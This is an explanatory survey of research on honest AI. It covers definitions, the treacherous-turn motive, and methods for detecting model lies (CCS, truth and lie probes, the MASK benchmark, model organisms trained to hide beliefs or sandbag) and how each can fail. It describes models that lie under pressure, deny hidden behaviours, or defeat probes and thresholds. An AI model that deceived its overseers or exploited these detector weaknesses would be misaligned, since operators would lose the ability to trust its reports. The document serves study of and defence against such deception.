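# Honest AI: making models assert only what they believe

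## What honest AI means and how the problem was posed in 2022

Honest AI is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. It concerns how what a language model (a neural network that produces text) tells its users can differ from what it holds to be true. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Hendrycks and Woodside, 2022) divided the problem into creating models that output only what they hold to be true and determining what models hold to be true, perhaps by analysing their internal representations. "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential.

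Showing that a model said something it does not believe requires separate evidence of what it believes, so work on the first part depends on the second. "Belief" is a working term here, and usually means the answer a model gives consistently when it is not under pressure to say otherwise. A lie is a statement that contradicts the model's belief, although some definitions also require an intent to mislead.

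Hendrycks and Woodside put honest AI under alignment, their category for hazards that come from models pursuing the wrong goals. In a footnote, they say that lie detection would fit better under monitoring, their category for tools that help people watch a model, but that they kept it with honesty for simplicity. Training for honesty changes what a model says, while a lie detector alerts the people in charge without changing the model, so a developer could succeed at one and fail at the other.

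Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) still use this definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, calling an AI system honest if it accurately reports its beliefs about the world. Applying the definition still depends on knowing those beliefs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses the possibility that a capable model's outputs do not reflect its internal beliefs, which it treats as a fundamental obstacle to any safety argument that rests on honesty.

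### Honesty, accuracy and truthfulness

Honesty is easy to confuse with accuracy and truthfulness. A model is accurate when its beliefs match the facts. It is truthful when what it asserts is true, which requires accurate beliefs as well as honesty. Suppose a model has absorbed from its training text the common mistake that the capital of Australia is Sydney rather than Canberra. If a user asks for the capital and the model answers "Sydney", it is being honest but not truthful.

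| The model believes | The model says | Accurate belief? | Honest answer? | True answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | Yes | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | No | No | Yes |

Checking a model's answers against the facts doesn't test its honesty, which depends on whether it asserts what it believes. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. If it believes the answer is Canberra but says Sydney, it is lying. If it believes the answer is Sydney and says so, it is honestly mistaken and needs better information, not more honesty. A model could also believe the answer is Sydney but say Canberra, perhaps because it is trying to mislead the user and has its facts wrong. A fact-check would pass this dishonest answer because it happens to be correct, and would fail the honest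 mistake.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote the same distinctions as rules that hold for every statement S:

- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.

Evans and colleagues call a system with perfectly accurate beliefs "undeluded." A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it says only what it believes and believes only what is true. A truthful system need not be both, as the accidental Canberra answer shows. Evans and colleagues still expect a fully truthful system to be almost certainly honest, presumably because a system that routinely says things it does not believe cannot keep being right by luck. They also point out that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements trivially satisfies all three rules.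 To be useful, a system also has to answer questions.

Their definition of "lie" differs from the one above. They doubted that anyone could ascribe beliefs to the models of 2021, so they defined an AI lie as a falsehood that the system selects for its own benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. By that definition, the accidental Canberra answer is not a lie, because it is true.

### Why honesty and not truthfulness

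Hendrycks and Woodside chose the narrower notion deliberately. They observed that research on truthful AI usually pursues accuracy, calibration and honesty together. (A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that when it predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time.) Accuracy is a general capability, so training for it also makes the model more powerful overall, while training for honesty doesn't have to.

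*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022), explains the reasoning behind this at more length. They call it a capabilities externality when an attempt to improve a safety measure also raises a model's general abilities. A more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if it acts destructively or if someone directs it maliciously. A team that raises a truthfulness score by teaching its model more facts has therefore not clearly reduced the overall risk, and the rest of the field would probably have taught later models those facts anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to measure general capability alongside their safety metric, so that they can show they have improved the balance between the two.

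The first empirical claim here is that honesty does not improve automatically as models become more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside saw little evidence that it does, and they suspected that dishonesty might become a more viable strategy for models more able to succeed at it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later supported their main point, finding that larger models were more accurate but no more honest under pressure. The second claim is that work on honesty does not change general capability, and comparing small and large models cannot settle that.

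Hendrycks and Woodside qualified the second claim themselves. Lie detection could uncover knowledge that a model has but does not display, which developers could then use to draw out more advanced behaviour. They thought that techniques aimed at a model's concept of truth, rather than at querying its knowledge, might avoid this. The concern has some basis, since *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had already noted that models sometimes give worse answers when they know how to produce better ones. A method that closed this gap would make a model both more honest and more useful, so the externalities of honesty work are probably not always zero, though smaller than those of truthfulness work.

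Evans and colleagues considered the same choice and went the other way. They wanted standards that laws or industry bodies could enforce, and for that purpose honesty has several drawbacks:

- An inspector can check a statement against the world, but checking it against a belief requires an account of what the system believes. A developer who wanted to escape the check could build a system too opaque for anyone to say.
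- A future product may consist of many connected AI systems. One part might sincerely pass on a falsehood that other parts could have corrected, much as a company's spokesperson can repeat in good faith what her colleagues know to be wrong. Nobody has then been dishonest.
- If training rewards a false statement and also rewards honesty, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion.

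They proposed instead that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that a contemporary system could feasibly have recognised as such. They still thought certifying honesty could be part of a wider standard.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in purpose. A regulator needs a test that an outsider can apply to any system, and truth is easier to test than honesty. Somebody who fears deliberate deception needs to distinguish lies from mistakes, which a truth standard cannot do. Strategic delusion is harder to dismiss, because it would defeat a safety researcher's test as well as a regulator's. If a developer rewarded a model for answering "Sydney" and penalised it for lying, the model might come to believe that answer and would then pass every honesty check.

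### What honesty is meant to prevent

The main motive for research on honest AI is concern about a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while people can still correct it and acts against them once they cannot. This is easier for a model that can deceive strategically, that is, make statements it in some sense knows to be false in order to gain an advantage. Such a model could misdescribe its plans to its operators and carry them out when it is too late to intervene. Hendrycks and Woodside thought honesty research could help either by detecting the dishonesty, which could reveal the plan, or by making the model inherently honest, so that operators could ask about its plans.

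Deception can be a problem even if a model has no malice. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that training might inadvertently favour deception because deceiving people can be a good way to win their approval. They compared this to Volkswagen designing cars to cheat emissions tests.

Hendrycks and Woodside gave further reasons to make AI honest. Human monitors get a more accurate impression of an honest model's beliefs. AI systems can cooperate more easily when they can rely on each other's statements. Honesty also makes collusion harder, since collusion often depends on secrecy and lies. Hendrycks and Mazeika added that honesty would limit persuasion, because many forms of it are dishonest.

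Most of these ideas had appeared a year earlier in the 2021 paper, which had a section on making model outputs honest and truthful and placed it under monitoring, next to calibration. The section described everyday failures, such as models producing fluent but entirely fabricated explanations and giving different ones when asked again. It suggested that researchers build evaluations to catch such inconsistency. The paper hardly mentions existential risk. In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that he and his coauthors had kept the subject implicit so as not to put off academic readers. He made the connection explicit for the newsletter's readers, saying that making models honest is a way to avoid many treacherous turns. The 2022 post, written for readers who already took existential risk seriously, dropped truthfulness from the goal and moved honesty from monitoring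 to alignment.

Hendrycks and Woodside rated each of their problems from one to three dots on three criteria, and gave honest AI three for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues defined in 2021, three dots for importance mean that progress directly reduces the more plausible risks of permanent catastrophe, three for neglectedness mean that leading conferences publish few related papers, and two for tractability mean that researchers can expect reliable, continual progress. The corresponding problem in 2021 received only two dots for neglectedness, but it was broader and included calibration. Hendrycks and Woodside expected the neglect to end soon, because the idea of "faithful outputs" was easy to sell to machine learning researchers. They could point to demonstrations that models can lie and to a forthcoming paper on clusters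 of true and false statements inside models, very probably the one by Collin Burns and colleagues.

### Objections

Hendrycks and Woodside also listed criticisms, without necessarily agreeing with them:

- Existing studies goad models into lying in contrived situations and do not examine lies that arise under realistic conditions.
- The current tools are very fragile.
- Future models that are adaptive and self-aware could circumvent honesty techniques.
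- Heavy selection for models that are both powerful and honest might produce models that tend to seek power without knowing it.
- Full honesty could make models very unpleasant.

The first four depend on evidence about particular methods, but the last can be examined from the definition alone. The worry is that "the truth is terrible", and that an extremely honest model might act like a cynical activist and attack everyone's fundamental beliefs. Few people would pay for such a model, and it might do psychological harm.

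This treats honesty as a duty to disclose, but under the definition a model that asserts only what it believes may keep most of its beliefs to itself. If a user shows it a weak poem, it can't call the poem brilliant, but it can talk about the lines it likes or decline to give a verdict. This argument is an inference, and Hendrycks and Woodside do not make it. Evans and colleagues come close when they say that a rule against falsehoods should almost never require a system to divulge particular information and should always let it stay silent, but they are writing about truthfulness, not honesty. The argument also has limits, because a refusal can give the answer away, and a user who asks a blunt question may still find silence unpleasant.

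The same permission weakens honesty as a safeguard. A model with a hidden plan could refuse to discuss it, or mislead its operators with statements it believes, without lying. Follow-up questions help to some extent. Evans and colleagues suggest asking a truthful system whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. An honest system asked the same question would have to admit what it believes or conspicuously decline to answer.

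### Probes and detection scores

Hendrycks and Woodside hoped for techniques that could reliably detect when a model's representations conflict with its outputs. Much of the research on this uses activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. A large model computes thousands of them for each word at each layer. Their overall pattern may differ between statements the model takes to be true and statements it takes to be false, even though no single number is labelled "true" or "false".

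A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true. They feed the model statements labeled true or false ("Canberra is the capital of Australia", "Sydney is the capital of Australia"), record the activations, and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as "true". The researchers then test the probe on statements it was not trained on. If the probe classifies a statement as false while the model is asserting it, that is some evidence that the model is lying. A lie detector is any method that scores how likely a statement is to be a lie. Some lie detectors are probes, and others use only the text a model produces.

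A detector gives a score, so somebody has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of lies it flags at that threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of honest statements it flags by mistake. A lower threshold catches more lies but also raises more false alarms. When lies are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most alarms false. If 100 of 10,000 statements are lies, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 lies and 495 honest statements, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues made the general point that detectors of unusual behaviour need to catch most hazards with few false alarms, or their operators will tire of responding.

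Researchers often compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest statements score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would use, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many lies when the threshold is strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

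## Finding out what a model believes

The two main ways to find out what a model believes are to try to read its beliefs from its activations and to ask it when it has no reason to lie. Reading activations could in principle work even on a model that lies whenever anyone asks. Asking is simpler and works on models whose activations outsiders cannot see, but it assumes that a model with no reason to lie will answer honestly.

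### Contrast-Consistent Search

The probes described above learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. People can't label a statement reliably if they don't know whether it is true, and where their labels are wrong, the probe may learn what people believe instead of what the model believes. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to train a probe without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. In a comment, Woodside described the paper as an empirical attempt at something similar to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when we can't trust its answers.

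The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. It has five steps:

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write each one out with both answers, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Without this step, the probe could simply learn which word the text ends with.
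4. Use a probe to turn each version's activations into a probability that the version is true. Call this p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.
5. Adjust the probe's weights, leaving the model itself alone, to make this loss as small as possible on average:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term zero, so the second term penalises indecision and is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Burns and colleagues get an answer by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and counting anything above 0.5 as a yes.

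Suppose the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 for the question about cats. The first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The answer is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, a fairly confident yes. If the probe gave 0.5 for both, the first term would be zero but the second would be 0.25, so training pushes the probe away from that solution.

A probe that outputs 0 for every true statement and 1 for every false one also has a loss of zero. CCS can therefore sort statements into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and reported the better one.

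The researchers tested CCS on six language models published between 2019 and 2021 and on ten datasets, which included film reviews to classify as positive or negative and questions about common sense. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment to stop them favouring one answer (the "calibrated zero-shot" score). CCS was also about half as sensitive as the models' own answers to the wording of the question. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed. These averages exclude the model T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

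In the test most relevant to honesty, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to try to make the model imitate the mistakes. Most of the models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so UnifiedQA apparently still represented the right answers when it was giving more wrong ones.

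This is weaker evidence about belief than it seems. The scoring used the better of the two labellings, so a probe that tracked the answers of somebody who is always wrong would score as well as one that tracked the truth. The scoring also compared the probe's output with the correct answers rather than with the model's beliefs, so a probe that read those beliefs perfectly would lose points wherever the model was mistaken.

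### Whose opinion the probe finds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argued that the CCS loss has nothing specifically to do with knowledge. Take any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of words. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is zero:

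- First term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0.
- Second term: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

A probe that answers "yes" to every question with an even number of words therefore meets CCS's standard as well as any probe can. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might never find them, and a simple probe might be unable to express such a rule. Farquhar and colleagues point out that what the probe picks up then depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, and nobody has a strong reason to expect that feature to be the model's knowledge.

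Their experiments show that it often isn't. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, CCS probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of them sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her view several times.

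In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general position but didn't give her answer to any particular question. The task was to classify texts by topic. On texts about companies, where her position made a difference, almost half of the CCS probes learned her answer. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so a researcher who trained just one could easily have got either result.

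This is a serious problem for detecting lies, because a model talking to a user has to keep track of both what the user thinks and what is true. If the user's opinion is more prominent, the probe could report it as the model's belief, and a model that flattered the user would look honest. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods that work without labels to have the same problem.

The consistency rule may also contribute little. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Emmons, who noticed in the original results that a much simpler method was 97–98% as effective as CCS. That method takes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations for each question and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Most of CCS's effectiveness therefore seems to come from pairing the two versions, which does not exclude Alice's opinion.

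### Models that know better than they answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, got more encouraging results, mainly with labelled probes. They built model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods. They trained eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly if the prompt contains "Alice" and makes systematic mistakes if it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the true sum, so the model accepts 12 + 34 = 56 when Bob is in the prompt. Because the researchers know both rules, they can check whether a probe's output matches the truth or Bob's answers.

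The probes trained on Alice's prompts only. Mallen and colleagues then applied them to Bob's prompts and measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance they recovered:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a labelled probe that uses both versions of each question, recovered 89% of the gap between them. When it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%, or an AUROC of a little under 0.8. This harder test is closer to the situation that matters for advanced AI, where people can label only the questions they can check.

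CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test. When it trained on all the prompts, including Bob's, it recovered only 15%, even though the researchers used correct answers to decide which of its two groups was the true one. Mallen and colleagues say its designers intended it to be trained on all the prompts. A labelled probe trained directly on Bob's prompts recovered about 98% of the gap, so the model did contain the knowledge. These results support Farquhar and colleagues' criticism of methods without labels, but they also suggest that labelled probes can find something close to a belief that persists when the model's answers change. The labelled probes worked best in the middle layers of the network. In later layers, it was harder to predict whether a probe trained on Alice's prompts would work on Bob's.

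Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection, which does not require recovering the right answer. They recorded the normal outputs of a set of probes, one for each layer, on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question where the pattern of outputs was unusual. This detector, built without any examples of untruthful behaviour, separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. An operator can learn from such a flag that something is different about how the model reached its answer, but not what the model believes or whether it is lying.

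The main limitation is that the researchers planted the flaw themselves, using a small amount of extra training and a name as the trigger. That training did not reward the models for hiding what they knew. A model that learned to deceive people for its own ends might represent the truth in a way that is harder to read.

### Asking without pressure

MASK, the 2025 benchmark by Ren and colleagues, does not use activations at all. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, and the data company Scale AI. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test compares what a model states under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally:

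1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where honesty conflicts with some other aim, for example by asking it to write a press statement. The model's claim is its statement, S.
2. Without the pressure prompt, the researchers ask the model about the proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they are the model's belief, B. If not, the model counts as having no belief.
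3. A second language model reduces each response to a definite claim. Vague phrases such as "some people say" do not count as one.
4. A program compares S with B. If they conflict, the model has lied. Comparing B with the known answer gives the model's accuracy.

Ren and colleagues left out prompts in which "new evidence suggests" something false, because these might change what the model believes, and a model that repeats a falsehood it now believes is not lying. They also excluded matters of opinion and obvious fiction.

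The researchers checked the method in two ways. People labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it had just lied, with wording meant to take it out of any role it had been playing. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly been honest or dishonest. This is useful evidence that MASK detects what the model itself labels as lying, but it is not fully independent, because both methods rely on the model being honest once the pressure is off. A model that told the same lie with and without pressure would pass as honest, and catching it would require evidence from outside its answers.

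For some examples, MASK does not elicit a belief. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses the 500 private examples, reports that 27% of them give the model the relevant facts in its instructions and then encourage it to mislead the user. The benchmark assumes that the model believes these facts. The leaderboard also reports that about half of the disinformation prompts, and 15–25% of those in the other categories, ask outright for a claim that contradicts the model's beliefs. Hendrycks and Woodside's complaint that studies goad models into lying therefore still partly applies to MASK. It measures how models behave when pushed, so its lie rates do not estimate how often models lie in ordinary use.

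### How honest models are under pressure

Of the ten models in Ren and colleagues' main table of 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, because many responses were evasive or came from models with no consistent belief.

Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. A rank correlation of +1 means that ordering the models by compute gives the same order as ordering them by score, and −1 means the reverse order. Larger models tended to know more but lie more often. Some of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, because a model without a consistent belief cannot lie by MASK's definition, and Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often gave consistent answers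 to the neutral questions. They attribute high honesty scores to design decisions and later training rather than to scale alone.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They measured how strongly each model preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less on MASK.

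Scores have since risen a lot. By September 2025, the top score on the leaderboard in Scale AI's *MASK* was 96.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 95.3% when allowed to reason before answering. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview (*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of one of its reports) and 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 (Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy*, 2026).

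| Model | Honesty score | Source and date of result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 37.0% | Ren and colleagues, 2025 |
| GPT-4o | 55.5% | Ren and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | Ren and colleagues, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning) | 95.3% | Scale AI, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% | *Honesty & Hallucinations*, April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% | *Honesty & Hallucinations*, April 2026 |
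| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | Mashable, April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% | *Honesty & Hallucinations*, April 2026 |

The honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so a model also gets credit for evading and for having no clear belief. Scale Labs puts these responses at roughly 25–35% of the total. If that still holds, a model that scores 95% gives a plainly honest answer only 60–70% of the time. A member of Ren's team defended this choice in an online comment, arguing that a model that always evades tells no lies of commission, but acknowledged that lies of omission also count as evasion, even though they too can manipulate what a user believes.

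The improvement is probably real, but the scores may overstate it. The pressure prompts were developed against seven particular models, including versions of Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, to find situations that made those models lie. Later models did not face prompts aimed at their own weaknesses. Developers can also train on the public examples, which is why Scale AI keeps a private set.

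Some developers' models have improved more than others. On the September 2025 leaderboard, several models still scored below 50%, including Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Medium 3. Reasoning before answering does not explain the difference. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72% to 82%, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's only from 49% to 50%, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored slightly lower on its high reasoning setting than on its low one.

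## Detecting lies from a model's activations

MASK cannot detect a lie that a model tells both with and without pressure. A probe might, because it checks the model's activations for signs of dishonesty and does not need the answer to change. Researchers train such probes on text labelled as true or false, or as honest or dishonest. It is hard to show that a probe detects dishonesty itself and not something that happened to accompany it in the training examples.

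### From truth probes to lie probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify statements on various topics as true or false from the activations a model produced while reading them. The classifier was highly accurate. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) then tried it on negated statements, such as "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'", and it failed. They concluded that it had learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training examples but not elsewhere. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, included negated statements in the training data and proposed an explanation for the failure.

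They approximate the activations for a statement as:

activations ≈ topic average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are directions in activation space. t_G points from false to true for every statement, while t_P does so only for affirmative statements and reverses for negated ones. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap it measures between true and false is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|², which is zero if the two vectors are equally long. Training on both kinds of statement isolates t_G, which separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98 on a small Llama model. The resulting detector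 was 94% accurate on lies the model told in more realistic scenarios.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained on honest and dishonest instructions instead of true and false statements. Later studies often use their probe for comparison. The method has five steps:

1. Take a set of factual statements and put each one after two different instructions, one telling the model to be honest and one telling it to be dishonest.
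2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at one layer for the tokens (words or parts of words) of the statement, leaving out the end.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which turns the probe's weighted total, z, into a probability of dishonesty, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Fitting adjusts the weights until the probability is high after the dishonest instruction and low after the honest one.
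4. To score a new response, average the probe's scores over its tokens.
5. Run the probe on ordinary answers to everyday requests, which are presumably honest, and set the threshold so that it flags only 1% of them.

The last step needs no examples of lies, which is convenient because real ones are hard to find. But the 1% rate holds only for text that resembles those ordinary answers.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the pooled scores of individual tokens from all the ordinary answers, when it should have averaged the scores within each answer first. Pooling gives long answers more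 influence than short ones. Suppose 98 answers of 100 tokens each score 0.1 throughout, and two one-token answers score 0.8. A threshold just above 0.1 would flag only about 0.02% of the tokens but 2% of the answers. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on the same role-playing test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the threshold was unstable, and that a small change such as using a different layer could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

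### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues also asked whether detectors still work on more capable models, and on models that learned to lie in training. They compared four:

- Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe.
- Their own "Did-You-Lie" probe. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at the point where it answers yes or no.
- A classifier that uses no activations. After the model's response, the researchers ask 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and record how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each.
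- A second language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which judges whether the first one lied. It reads the response and the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

In the first test, models were pressured, given a role to play or directly instructed to lie about trivia. The test included only questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging because lies by capable models would matter most, but the test covered only lies that the models were told or encouraged to tell.

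The second test used 13 model organisms built on two Qwen models. Each has one of seven hidden behaviours and denies it when asked. One organism assumes the user is a woman. If the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "allée". If the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing it, then says it has no information. Other organisms invent academic citations or deliberately do badly on maths questions in English.

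The detectors other than the judge did much worse on these organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
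| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy was close to chance, but it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, with a median AUROC of 0.75. Its threshold, which was set on ordinary text, was in the wrong place. An auditor would struggle to find a better threshold without labelled lies from the suspected model.

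Cooney and colleagues tested whether training was responsible by giving an unmodified Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests the extra training had damaged its signal.

### Proving that a test model is lying

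The judge did best on the model organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favoured it. The judge reads the chain of thought, and Cooney and colleagues had discarded any response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

It is hard to test a lie detector on a representative set of lies. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so researchers must first show what their test model believes. Any method that shows this is itself a kind of lie detector. The tests can therefore include only lies that somebody can already detect in at least one setting, and detectors may do worse on other lies.

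Skipping the check causes a different problem, because the model may not be lying at all. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might repeat the words as a reflex. In either case, a probe that detected no lie would be right. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and noted that the models probably did not see themselves as underperforming. Even before any special training, Llama 3.3 70B, a common starting point for such organisms, falsely confessed to hidden goals or similar tendencies in answer to 4 of 22 questions. Both the successes and the failures of earlier detectors are therefore hard to interpret.

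The organisms were trained on their chains of thought, so they could also be repeating memorised text. Cooney and colleagues tested this with new tasks where the hidden belief was relevant but nobody asked about it. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60% of cases on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of questions. These results make simple memorisation less likely, but they don't rule out a broader learned habit.

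Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They think detectors could still be useful alongside other tools in audits, where a moderate signal is enough to prompt a closer look.

### Role-play and whose belief counts

A probe can also fail because it has learned to detect something other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt 15 personas that deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They collected 8,916 responses, pairing each persona's false answers with true answers the same model gave as its usual assistant self.

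Most existing probes separated these answers well. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the default prompt, so a probe could do well by detecting only the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the persona prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually rated the true answer as more dishonest than the false one.

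Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many probes were tracking whether the model had followed its instructions. A flat-earther prompt calls for false answers, so a true answer disobeys it. To separate correctness from obedience, they used questions such as 7 + 6 with an instruction to answer in square brackets. "(13)" is correct but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. All but one of the existing probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception scored far below chance on other tests.

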